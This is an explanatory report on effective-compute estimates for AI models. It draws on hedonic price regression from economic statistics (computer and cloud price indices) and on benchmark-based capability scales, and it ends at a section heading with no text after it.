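# Hedonic adjustment for new model architectures in effective-compute estimates

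## Effective compute and models with no earlier counterpart

Effective compute measures the computation used to train an AI model, adjusted for improvements in training efficiency. It restates that computation as the amount an older, fixed method would have needed to reach the same capability, much as an economist restates a 1990 salary in today's money. The adjustment is simple in principle when new models are better versions of old ones, but hard when a model belongs to a kind that nobody was building at the date of the fixed method. Statistical agencies face a similar problem when a product goes on sale that had no price the year before. One of their tools is hedonic regression, which estimates how much each measurable feature of a product adds to its price. Whether a similar regression could put new kinds of AI model on the same scale as old ones is an open question, and the answer matters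 to any law that limits training by the amount of computation.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, that computers perform to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

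For language models there is a shortcut, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived from the structure of the network. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. That gives 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

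training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The European Commission (2025) calculates in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

In the shortcut, Kaplan and colleagues ignored the parameters that turn tokens into numbers and the part of the compute that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. That part is small only when the model is wide compared with that length. The formula also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, and the Commission offers it only for "some dense" large language models. For an image generator in the same annex, the Commission instead estimated compute from hardware use. It multiplied 200,000 chip-hours by a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP a second and an assumed 50%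 utilisation to get about 10^23 FLOP. The utilisation figure is the weak point of this method. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for that research group's database of models, puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50%, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

Estimators must also decide which computation to count toward a model. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, and the Commission's guidelines allow a developer to leave out the parent's training. Leaving it out can later look like progress. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its compute, according to an Epoch AI newsletter post on software progress, but the 3% does not include the training of BERT.

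### From training compute to effective compute

A FLOP count doesn't measure how efficiently a developer used the compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured this by training newer networks on the same images as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. This factor depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and the factor would have been 30 if its developers had stopped there.

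Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and training became 25 times more efficient. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two figures to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in "effective training compute". They defined the term by asking how much less computation it took to train the models of 2018 than it would have taken to "scale up" the models of 2012 until they performed as well. Scaling up meant more compute, the extra parameters and data that go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They had first thought of asking what an elite team of 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer.

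The restriction on cleverness makes the definition usable because it fixes a reference method, meaning one architecture and training recipe frozen at a base date. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the reference method's compute must grow to match a newer method. In the simplest case, effective compute is that gain multiplied by training compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the efficiency gain from a new method as a function of compute, f(C), because it may vary with scale. If the reference method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). For example, if f(C) is 5 when C is 10^24 FLOP, the new method needs 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The effective compute of a model trained with the new method on T FLOP is the value E for which E/f(E) = T. When f is constant, effective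 compute is T times that constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this simpler form, writing capability as a function of efficiency times training compute, with the qualification that this holds only if progress is independent of scale.

There is evidence that the efficiency gain from a new architecture sometimes depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained two families of small language models, one with the LSTM, a network design from before 2017, and one with the Transformer, the design that replaced it. They compared the two by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. In their fitted curves, the part of the loss that training can remove falls with compute to the power 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting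 the two curves equal shows that a Transformer's effective compute, in LSTM terms, grows as its training compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore multiplies the efficiency gain by about 2.4. The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, as Epoch AI points out, so any figure for modern models depends on extending the curves by several orders of magnitude.

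When an efficiency gain varies with scale, its estimate depends heavily on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers, all with the same improvement over the ordinary dense design. For these same models, the gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM but is a constant factor of 2 when measured against a dense Transformer. An effective-compute figure is therefore hard to interpret without its reference method.

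### Why a limit on training would use it

Laws that single out powerful models often identify them by training compute, which a developer can calculate before training starts. But the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after the base date is equivalent to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the base date. A threshold that began at 10^25 would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 to cover the same models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, concludes that the threshold must fall once developers can use less compute than it specifies to train models that could cause catastrophes.

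An effective-compute limit would include the adjustment, but also any error in the assumed rate of efficiency growth, and that error compounds each year. The run in the example is worth 4 × 10^24 if efficiency doubles each year and 10^26 if it rises tenfold. *The Closing Window* cites an even wider range of published estimates, from 3 to 60 times a year.

Heim and Koessler raise the more basic problem that effective compute is always relative to some measure of performance. The same model can have one value when judged by its loss and another when judged by its score on a mathematics test, and developers and regulators have not agreed which measure to use. No one can measure a model's effective compute until the model exists, either. Heim and Koessler think a standard version might one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but for now they advise regulators not to use effective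 compute.

### When there is nothing earlier to compare

In the cases discussed so far, the reference method could match the new one with enough compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that better algorithms also "enable qualitatively new capabilities", which an efficiency factor measures poorly. Hernandez and Brown's measurements begin with AlexNet because no earlier system had reached its accuracy, and they did not try to work out how much compute earlier methods would have needed. They suggested that DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, could easily have needed 1,000 or more times as much compute to play Go at AlphaGo's level. With brute-force search as the baseline, the figure becomes "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning". In Gundlach and colleagues' formal version, if the reference method stops improving before it reaches the new model's level,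 f(C) has no value there, and the matching compute is, informally, infinite.

Economists call the corresponding difficulty with prices the new-goods problem. *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a chapter of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) manual on consumer prices, describes the standard method, the matched-model index, in which price collectors return to the same shops and record the prices of exactly the same items. This method fails when a new good appears. The chapter's example is the zip fastener, which made people better off as soon as they could buy it in place of buttons. An index that includes zips only once they have two successive prices misses that first gain. To capture it, a statistician would have to compare the zip's first price with a hypothetical price in the previous period, when supply was zero, and the IMF considers the tools for estimating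 such a price impractical for routine use.

In economic theory, the missing price is a "virtual" price, just high enough that nobody would have bought the product (*Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*). Its level depends on the assumed demand curve. The economist Jerry Hausman used a straight-line approximation, which reaches zero demand at a finite price, while Robert Feenstra used a curve on which demand never quite reaches zero, so the virtual price is infinite. *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* compares the approaches and notes that the infinite price leads to higher estimated gains. The estimates therefore depend partly on the choice of curve, which substitutes for some of the information an observed price would have provided.

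The parallel with effective compute is useful but inexact. A price index compares prices at fixed quality, much as effective compute compares computation at fixed capability, but the two need different measures of quality. The IMF's *Treatment of Quality Change*, from the companion manual on producer prices, explains that statisticians judge quality by price: if a computer with a 3-gigahertz processor sells for $325 more than one with 2 gigahertz, the extra gigahertz is worth $325. Analysts can't judge a model's capability by its training FLOP, because a large training run may have gone badly, so they have to use tests. A regression for AI models would therefore express capability as a function of training compute and design, and the analyst would then solve the equation for compute.

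That last step magnifies errors because capability rises slowly with compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve for the Transformer, a 10% difference in the removable part of the loss corresponds to roughly a threefold difference in training compute.

The analogy is also loose in a second way, which makes measurement easier for AI. Anyone with enough chips can still train a model by an old method and measure its performance, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the LSTM, whereas nobody can go back and sell zips in the year before their invention. At the frontier, training by the old method is too expensive because it needs many times the compute of the new one. If the old method's performance levels off too early, no amount of compute will match the new method. The matching compute is then infinite and gives no usable estimate, whereas Feenstra's infinite price still yields a finite gain to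 consumers if the products are close enough substitutes.

### Three kinds of new model

A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into many sub-networks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore has two parameter counts, total and active, and Epoch AI uses the active count to calculate training compute. For a model with 400 billion total parameters, 20 billion active parameters, and 10 trillion training tokens, this gives 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total count would give a figure twenty times as large.

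A reasoning-trained model goes through a further stage of training, largely by reinforcement learning, in which it generates long attempts at problems and the training process rewards those that succeed. Generating these attempts takes much of the stage's computation, which is why Epoch AI estimates that stage's compute separately from that of ordinary training. The model also uses more inference compute, the computation needed to produce an answer, each time someone queries it.

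The remaining kind differs in modality, the type of input or output, which may be images, audio, video, or the movements of a robot. Only some of these models share most of their design with language models. Their results often have no counterpart in tests made for text.

The IMF's manual on producer prices says that a new product usually has a familiar characteristic at a new level, like the faster processor. Occasionally it has one that is "completely new", and the manual leaves open how a compiler should value that. An AI model may also produce a new kind of output. For each of the three kinds of model, an analyst therefore has to ask whether it is a new combination of old characteristics, has a new characteristic, or produces something new. If it is only a new combination, a regression on older models may already contain the numbers needed to place it. A new characteristic has no value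 in the base period, so an analyst can estimate its effect only from later models and then project it backwards. A new kind of output creates a problem before any estimation, because a model that folds laundry and a model that writes essays may have no test in common, and then there is no capability to hold fixed.

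## Hedonic adjustment of computers, processors and cloud services

Manufacturers replaced computer models so quickly that official statisticians found the new-goods problem hard to ignore. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the consumer price index and the producer price index, which measures the prices domestic producers receive. *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, by Michael Holdway, who worked at the BLS, compares two desktop computers that each sold for $2,200. The one from 1993 had a 33-megahertz processor, 8 megabytes of memory and a 210-megabyte hard drive. The one from 1998 had a 450-megahertz processor, 128 megabytes of memory, an 8,000-megabyte hard drive and a DVD player. An index based only on the price tags would show no change over those five years.

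A matched-model index could compare very few personal computers from one year to the next. In one database, only 8% of the 1989 models survived unchanged into 1990, and 3% of the 1991 models into 1992. The National Academies' *At What Price?* (2002) gives an annual replacement rate of about 30% for the consumer price index as a whole.

### From cars to mainframes

The hedonic method began in the late 1930s, when Andrew Court related the prices of car models to characteristics such as power, speed and interior room. According to *The Role of Hedonic Methods in Measuring Real GDP* (Wasshausen and Moulton, 2006), he coined the term "hedonic" because these features made buyers happy. The method was little used in price statistics until 1961, when Zvi Griliches applied it to cars in a paper for a committee reviewing US price indices. The committee recommended that agencies explore it as a more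 objective way of handling quality change. In 1967, Gregory Chow applied it to mainframes, the large computers of the period, and calculated that their quality-adjusted prices had fallen 21% a year between 1960 and 1965.

Government statisticians were slow to adopt hedonic methods. Triplett (1991), in *Hedonic Methods in Statistical Agency Environments*, counts only one official US use before the 1980s, the Census Bureau's index of new house prices, which began in 1968. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, had no acceptable price index for computers, so it entered 100 for every year, as if computers had never become cheaper.

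In December 1985 the BEA replaced that constant with indices it had developed with IBM, which covered processors, disk drives, printers, displays and tape drives from 1972 onwards. For processors, the IBM economists used two characteristics, speed in millions of instructions a second and memory capacity. They compared the same model across years where they could, and used a regression on those characteristics to estimate the price of any model missing from one of the years.

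Landefeld and Grimm (2000), in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, list two estimates from this work for 1972 to 1984, annual price declines of 19% and 14%. Over twelve years, the first leaves prices at 8% of their starting level and the second at 16%. Both are far below the constant 100, but they differ by a factor of two. Ellen Dulberger, one of the IBM economists, also calculated matched-model indices from a rich set of computer data, and they fell more slowly than the hedonic ones.

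### From a regression to a price index

A hedonic regression starts from a list of products with their prices and characteristics. The analyst fits an equation such as

log price = a + b₁ × log speed + b₂ × log memory + error

by choosing the values of a, b₁ and b₂ that make the squared errors as small as possible. Because both sides are in logarithms, b₂ is a percentage response. If it equals 0.3, a computer with 1% more memory sells for about 0.3% more at the same speed. A feature that a computer either has or lacks, such as a DVD drive, enters as a dummy variable, which is 1 for computers that have it and 0 for the rest. The error is the part of the price that the listed characteristics leave unexplained.

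Hedonic regressions often use logarithms, but they don't have to. Holdway and his colleagues found that an equation in plain dollars performed best for desktop computers, while a logarithmic one did better for laser printers. Their desktop regression for June 1999 used 23 explanatory variables and data on 685 computers from manufacturers' websites, and it accounted for 96% of the variation in price. An extra megahertz added $3.53 to the price, an extra megabyte of memory added $1.69, and a DVD drive added $95. A Celeron, Intel's budget processor, lowered the price by $278 compared with a Pentium II.

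BLS used these figures to adjust the prices manufacturers reported. In Holdway's example, a manufacturer doubles a computer's memory from 32 to 64 megabytes and keeps the price at $1,500. The extra 32 megabytes are worth $53.95, so BLS subtracts that from the new price and records a 3.6% fall. If several features changed at once, the analyst added up their values.

Researchers outside the agencies more often took the index straight from the regression. In the time-dummy method, the analyst pools products from two periods and adds a variable D, which is 0 in the earlier period and 1 in the later one:

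log price = a + d × D + b₁ × log speed + b₂ × log memory + error

The coefficient d is the change in log price that speed and memory don't explain. If d is −0.20, quality-adjusted prices have fallen by 18%, because e^−0.20 is about 0.82. No model has to appear in both periods, but the regression assumes that speed and memory were worth the same in both. This assumption is more plausible when each regression covers only two adjacent periods. The regression also usually gives a computer that sold a hundred units as much weight as one that sold a million.

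The IBM economists' method, imputation, uses a separate regression for the base period to estimate what a new product would have cost then. Suppose the fitted equation for the base year is

log price = 5.645 + 0.6 × log speed + 0.3 × log memory

with natural logarithms, speed in gigahertz and memory in gigabytes. A typical computer of that year has 2 gigahertz and 8 gigabytes, and both its actual and predicted price are $800. A year later, the manufacturer replaces it with a model that has 3 gigahertz and 16 gigabytes and costs $900. The new model had no price in the base year, but the equation supplies one:

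$800 × (3/2)^0.6 × (16/8)^0.3 = $800 × 1.275 × 1.231 ≈ $1,256

Relative to that imputed price, $900 is a fall of 28%, although the listed price rose by 12.5%. If the coefficient on memory were 0.2 and the curve still passed through the old computer, the imputed price would be $1,172 and the fall would be 23%. The estimate is also less reliable if no computer in the base year had more than 8 gigabytes, because the analyst is then extending the curve beyond the data.

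The imputed price comes entirely from base-period data. This makes the method attractive for effective compute, because an AI model that nobody trained at the base date could, in principle, be assigned a base-date value from its characteristics.

### Why BLS changed its method for personal computers

BLS began its research on computers in 1987 and has used regression values in the producer price index since December 1990. In January 1998 it extended them to personal computers in the consumer price index. *Hedonic Quality Adjustments in the U.S. CPI* (Liegey 2002) reports a BLS estimate that the regressions lowered the growth of the personal computer index by 6.5% a year in the part of 1998 that BLS studied.

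Each quarter, Holdway's analysts needed about two weeks to collect and check data on 600 or more desktops and another two to fit and examine the regressions. Whenever a major new processor arrived, they also had to build a special model to value it.

BLS stopped using hedonic regressions for computers in the consumer price index in September 2003. It still regarded them as "successful and worthwhile", but components were changing so quickly that it preferred to look up their prices on the internet. Under the replacement method, attribute cost adjustment, an analyst values extra memory, for example, using a component price list. By 2008 the database for desktops held 250 to 300 such values, and BLS updated it monthly. According to BLS's *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*, the agency still used the method for personal computers in 2025, with five categories: processor model, memory, hard drive,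 video card and monitor size.

This alternative requires a market for individual parts. Manufacturers can buy memory separately, so it has a market price that doesn't need to be estimated by regression. AI developers have no market price for the capability that a change of architecture adds.

BLS judged the regression values for chip speed unreliable and never applied them to the consumer price index.

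### How much the regression changes the result

The gap between matched-model and hedonic indices varies widely from study to study.

| Products | Matched-model index, change per year | Hedonic index, change per year |
|---|---|---|
| US personal computers, 1989–92 | −20% | −31 to −32% (desktops), −23 to −24% (portables) |
| Desktop computers, 1994–98 | −30.6% | −31.0% |
| Notebook computers, 1994–98 | −24.6% | −26.3% |
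| Clothing sold by Amazon, 2013–17 | −3.1% | −1.0% |

Ariel Pakes explains one source of the gap between hedonic and matched-model indices in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* (2003). Products that stop being sold tend to be those losing market value. A matched-model index omits them in their last period, so it averages over the products that held their value best. In Pakes's data on personal computers, hedonic indices fell sharply while matched-model indices stayed near zero.

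The rows for 1994 to 1998 come from a study by Ana Aizcorbe, Carol Corrado and Mark Doms, who found almost no gap between the matched and hedonic indexes. They had quarterly data on both prices and sales, so they could follow old models for most of their lives. When computers with the Pentium II processor arrived, sellers cut the price of those with the Pentium I to keep them competitive, so the matched index captured the quality improvement. Landefeld and Grimm take this agreement as evidence that the hedonic declines were real, and it is good evidence for a market in which old products quickly lose value once a better one appears.

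A hedonic index doesn't necessarily fall faster, either. The clothing figures come from *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (Bajari, Cen and colleagues, 2021), which attributes part of such differences to small errors that compound when an index links many short periods. Liegey reports a similar result for audio equipment, where the BLS estimated that hedonic adjustment would have made the index about 1.4% higher in 1998.

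### What the coefficients mean

Sherwin Rosen showed in 1974 when a coefficient such as the $1.69 for a megabyte of memory can be read as the megabyte's value to a buyer or its production cost. Buyers differ in how much they want memory, and each picks a computer from the range on sale, choosing more memory until another megabyte is worth no more to them than its price. The price of a little more memory therefore equals its value to a buyer only at the computer that buyer chooses. With many competing sellers, it also equals each seller's cost of adding that memory to the computer it makes. The coefficient measures the value of a little more memory to buyers who chose computers at that point on the price curve, and it can provide very little information about buyers elsewhere on the curve.

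In Triplett's account, Rosen's result answered one of the agencies' main objections, that hedonic regressions had no basis in economic theory. It also meant that the shape of the price curve depends on how buyers and sellers are distributed, so analysts have to estimate it from data rather than derive it from theory.

Pakes dropped the assumption that competition keeps prices close to cost. *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument that the relation between characteristics and prices then reflects demand, costs and markups together, any of which can shift. If a rival launches a similar computer, the premium on large memories may shrink even though memory costs as much to make and is just as useful.

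Critics argue that price regressions count market power as quality. In the 1999 desktop regression, one manufacturer's computers cost $257 more than their specifications implied, and the equation cannot show whether buyers were paying for reliability or for the brand name. BLS dealt with this by giving such manufacturers their own dummy variables, which kept the premium out of the coefficients on memory and speed, and by adjusting only for technical changes. Wasshausen and Moulton, following Triplett, add that imperfect competition is also a problem for conventional price indices. A regression with capability as the outcome would avoid the problem of markups, but not the two problems described next.

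One problem is that a hedonic regression can include only the characteristics somebody has recorded. If a missing feature improves from one year to the next, a time-dummy regression counts the improvement as a price increase, and the index falls too slowly. A missing feature can also distort the coefficients on the others. If computers with large memories tend to have better screens and the data omit screens, the coefficient on memory will also include the value of the better screens. Triplett blamed much of the early trouble on economists who knew too little about the products to choose sensible variables.

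More recent work tries to recover the missing information from prices. Ehrlich and colleagues use a method by Timothy Erickson and Pakes with two regressions. The first predicts price levels from the listed features, and its errors serve as a stand-in for unrecorded quality, because headphones that cost more than their listed features justify presumably have something else that buyers want. The second predicts price changes from the listed features and those errors. For food, clothing and consumer electronics, the resulting indices rose 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points a year more slowly than traditional ones. Bajari and colleagues instead used neural networks to turn product descriptions and photographs into characteristics that predicted 80 to 90% of the variation in prices for clothing held back from training.

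Hedonic coefficients are also unstable, sometimes changing within months. BLS has used hedonic regressions for smartphones since 2018. In the first regression, an extra gigahertz of processor speed raised the log price by 0.20. That coefficient was 0.84 by November 2019 and 0.55 by April 2020. The coefficient for an extra gigabyte of working memory went from 0.27 to 1.03 to 0.08 within 2018.

The usual remedy is to re-estimate the equation each period. Ernst Berndt and Neal Rappaport did this yearly for personal computers and found that quality-adjusted prices fell an average of 39.8% a year from 1995 to 1999, compared with 33.3% in the BEA's index. Without quality adjustment, average desktop prices fell only 8.7% a year. The 6.5-point difference between the two adjusted estimates is small by comparison, but over four years it makes Berndt and Rappaport's price level about a third lower than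 the BEA's.

Defenders also point out that a price index depends on the predicted price of a whole computer, which can be accurate even when individual coefficients are wrong. This is a good defence as long as new products resemble the old ones, but it fails when characteristics that used to rise together no longer do, as happened with processors in the cloud.

### Characteristics nobody had sold before

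Liegey distinguishes products that re-bundle existing characteristics, products that upgrade them, and products with "never-seen-before" characteristics. A base-period regression can price re-bundled products directly and upgraded ones by applying the same coefficients beyond the range of the base-period data, but it has no coefficient for a never-seen-before characteristic.

In a recent case, BLS's smartphone regression for April 2020 included a variable for folding phones, which none of the five earlier regressions had. Its coefficient was 0.65, so a folding phone cost about 92% more than an ordinary phone with the same recorded features. To impute a 2018 price for a folding phone, an analyst would have to apply the 2020 premium and assume that buyers would have paid the same premium two years earlier.

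BLS used a similar method, which it called a "bridge regression", when a new generation of processor arrived. Analysts pooled computers with the old and new chips and removed many of the other variables to focus the estimate on the difference between the chips. This method requires a period when both chips are on sale. It also credits the new chip with any improvements that came with it but that the analysts left out of the regression.

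Even a reliable premium would miss part of the benefit. A hedonic imputation estimates the price a product would have sold for if it had been on the market, but before its launch nobody could buy it at any price. In 1940, John Hicks proposed using the product's virtual price, or reservation price, instead. Hausman later turned this idea into a practical method that estimates a demand curve from sales after the launch and extends it to the price at which sales would be zero.

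Suppose a new kind of phone costs $500 and sells 100,000 units in its first year, and the data imply that each extra dollar would lose 200 sales. If demand is a straight line, sales reach zero at $1,000. The price index then treats the launch as a fall from $1,000 to $500. The buyers' total gain is the triangle under the demand curve, or ½ × $500 × 100,000 = $25 million. In general, a straight line gives

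reservation price = observed price × (1 + 1/elasticity)

where the elasticity is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. It is 1 in this example. With an elasticity of 4, because buyers have close substitutes, the reservation price would be only $625, and with 0.5 it would be $1,500.

Hausman applied the method to mobile telephones, which the consumer price index had been slow to include. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, cite his finding that the omission biased the index for telecommunications upwards by about 2.3 percentage points a year. At that rate, the index would be about 25% too high after ten years.

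Like any virtual price, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the demand curve. The method also needs data on quantities, while a hedonic regression needs only prices and characteristics.

### Processors and the trouble with clock speed

A processor's clock speed, in megahertz or gigahertz, is the number of cycles it completes each second. It was a convenient characteristic because every manufacturer published it and buyers paid attention to it. But performance also depends on how much work the processor does in each cycle. Holdway warned that processors with the same clock speed could perform very differently, and that speeds were hard to compare across designs without a common test. By the late 1990s, designers had added larger caches, which keep data nearby, and circuits that guess the next instruction or run instructions out of order. The jump from 33 to 450 megahertz in his example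 therefore understated the improvement.

In the mid-2000s, heat ended the rapid rise in clock speeds, and manufacturers began putting several processing units, or cores, on each chip. Chips with many cores often run at lower clock speeds than chips with few, so a chip with a faster clock could now be weaker and cheaper than one with a slower clock. A regression estimated from older designs would have given the wrong values for the newer chips because it relied on the old relationship between clock speed and price.

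David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2018), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel had largely stopped cutting the list price of an existing chip when a better one came out. The official price index for processors was a matched-model index, which captures improvement only through such cuts, so it showed prices barely falling. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel measured performance by scores from a standard set of test programs instead of clock speed, and their hedonic index showed that prices were still falling rapidly. Matched-model and hedonic indices had agreed closely in the 1990s, but that agreement depended on sellers' pricing practices, which later changed.

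BLS began using time-dummy regressions for processors in the producer price index in 2018. The regressions used only published specifications: the numbers of cores and threads, cache size, power use, base frequency (the clock speed with all cores working) and turbo frequency (the highest clock speed a single core can reach).

### Cloud services with and without a performance score

Cloud providers rent out computing by the hour, and when a provider installs a newer processor, customers get a better service without any visible change. In November 2017, Amazon introduced a new generation of one of its services at the old price and said it performed 14% better. A 14% improvement at the same price is equivalent to a price cut of about 12%.

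BLS economists tested whether hedonic regressions could measure such changes, using the published prices of Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the second quarter of 2017 to the second quarter of 2019. They regressed the log of the hourly price on memory, the amount and type of storage, the operating system and some measure of the processor. Each regression covered two adjacent quarters and included a time dummy. To choose the variables, they repeatedly set aside part of the data, fitted candidate equations to the rest, and kept the one that best predicted the set-aside prices.

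Amazon published a performance score, the EC2 Compute Unit, for every service, so the economists could compare it directly with processor specifications. They ran the Amazon regressions once with the score and twice with specifications in its place. In six of the eight pairs of quarters, measured prices did not change.

| Measure of the processor | Q4 2017 to Q1 2018 | Q3 2018 to Q4 2018 |
|---|---|---|
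| Amazon's performance score | −2.9% | +6.9% |
| Specifications, with base frequency | −3.5% | +7.3% |
| Specifications, with turbo frequency | −4.1% | +8.7% |

Amazon never changed the price of a service that continued from one quarter to the next, so a matched-model index would have shown no price change in any quarter. All the measured change comes from services entering or leaving the market.

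The economists concluded that specifications could replace the score, and the estimates in the three rows are close to each other. They are also close to zero, given their margins of error. The 95% interval around the first figure runs from about −11% to +6%, and the one around +6.9% also includes zero. With so little price change in the data, the test could hardly have revealed a difference between the two approaches. The results are stronger evidence that the two approaches fit the data equally well, since every version explained 93 to 98% of the variation in Amazon's prices.

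The regression fit the data well, but its coefficients were not sensible. In the 2017 data, a 1% higher performance score was associated with a 1.9% higher price, while 1% more virtual processors was associated with a 1.6% lower price. By 2019 the signs had reversed, to −0.8% for the score and +1.3% for processors. Services with more virtual processors also had higher scores, so the regression could not separate the two effects. The combined effect was much steadier, as a service with 1% more of both cost about 0.3% more in 2017 and 0.5% more in 2019.

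Either regression gives a reasonable price for a service that increases the score and the number of virtual processors together. A new generation of chip, however, raises the score without changing the number of virtual processors, so its estimated value depends only on the score's coefficient. A 14% better score raises a service's estimated value by 29% with the 2017 coefficients but lowers it by 10% with the 2019 coefficients. The same problem would arise for any new design that changes only one of two characteristics that had always grown together, and the regression's fit to older products would not reveal it.

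Clock speed can be very misleading, as Microsoft's prices show. The regression for early 2019 explained more than 99% of the variation in price, but a 1% higher base frequency went with a 4.8% lower price. Google used the same processors for all its services in a region, and the one change of frequency in the period changed the price by about 0.1%.

A performance score avoids the need to list everything that makes a processor fast, and an AI benchmark could do the same for a model. But somebody has to keep producing the score for every product. Amazon had stopped publishing its score by 2021, Microsoft and Google had no equivalent, and the independent test suites covered too few of the processors in use to support a regression.

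## A quality-adjusted price index for AI services

Unlike most cloud services, AI models have a large public record of performance scores. Developers, research groups and independent leaderboards publish benchmark results for hundreds of models, and the companies that sell access to the models post their prices online. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines these scores and prices into a hedonic price index for text and code models sold through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model and are billed by the token. Its regression has one characteristic, capability, whereas the 1999 desktop regression had 23 variables. An effective-compute estimate would need the same characteristic but would measure FLOP instead of dollars.

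Using one overall measure also avoids an objection to hedonic methods for AI. In the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods need a stable set of measurable features, whereas AI often improves through architectural breakthroughs that no existing feature describes. A breakthrough that makes a model better at the tests raises its overall score even if the analyst doesn't know what changed. The hard part is then combining scores on many tests into one number.

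### Putting models on one capability scale

No single benchmark can do this. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and so would its much weaker predecessor. OpenAI's much later models o1 and o3 would probably both do so well on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, that it could not tell them apart. Exam designers deal with a similar problem through item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of it to whole benchmarks:

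expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%.

The equation can be used to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a newer one scores 88% on that benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and the newest scores 73% on the hard one. With slopes of 1, the second model is two units above the first, the hard benchmark is one unit above the second model, and the newest model is one unit above that, or four units above the oldest. This comparison depends entirely on the second model. If its training data had included some of the easy questions, and it would have scored only 73% without them, the gap between the oldest and newest models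 would be three units.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The fit put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. Epoch AI maintains a continuing version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index is rescaled to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, those two models have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

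Ratios of capability scores are meaningless when the index's zero is arbitrary. Bontadini and colleagues divide the token prices of frontier models by Epoch AI's index and find that the adjusted price fell 38.5% a year between March 2023 and March 2026, compared with 24.5% for the unadjusted price. The size of this adjustment depends on where Epoch AI set the zero. Going from 130 to 150 is a 15% improvement, but it would be a 67% improvement if the same two models had been scored at 30 and 50. A regression avoids this problem because its constant and its coefficient on capability adjust to the chosen zero and unit.

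Zhu built a separate scale from 4,605 scores, which cover 782 models and 64 benchmarks. The equation is the same S-shaped curve rearranged into a straight line:

log(score / (1 − score)) = a × (capability − difficulty) + error

The reference benchmark is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0.

Zhu used ten anchor benchmarks to link old models to new ones. Each had at least ten scores from models released before 1 July 2024 and ten from later models, and the later models' scores still varied enough to tell those models apart. Zhu fitted the anchors first, held them fixed, and then placed all the other benchmarks and models relative to them. This prevents a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the link between the two periods. However, a fault in an anchor affects the whole scale, and developers themselves reported 40% of the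 anchor scores, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks.

All these scales also assume that capability is one quantity. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. The opposite was true of some of Google's Gemini models.

### From the scale to a price index

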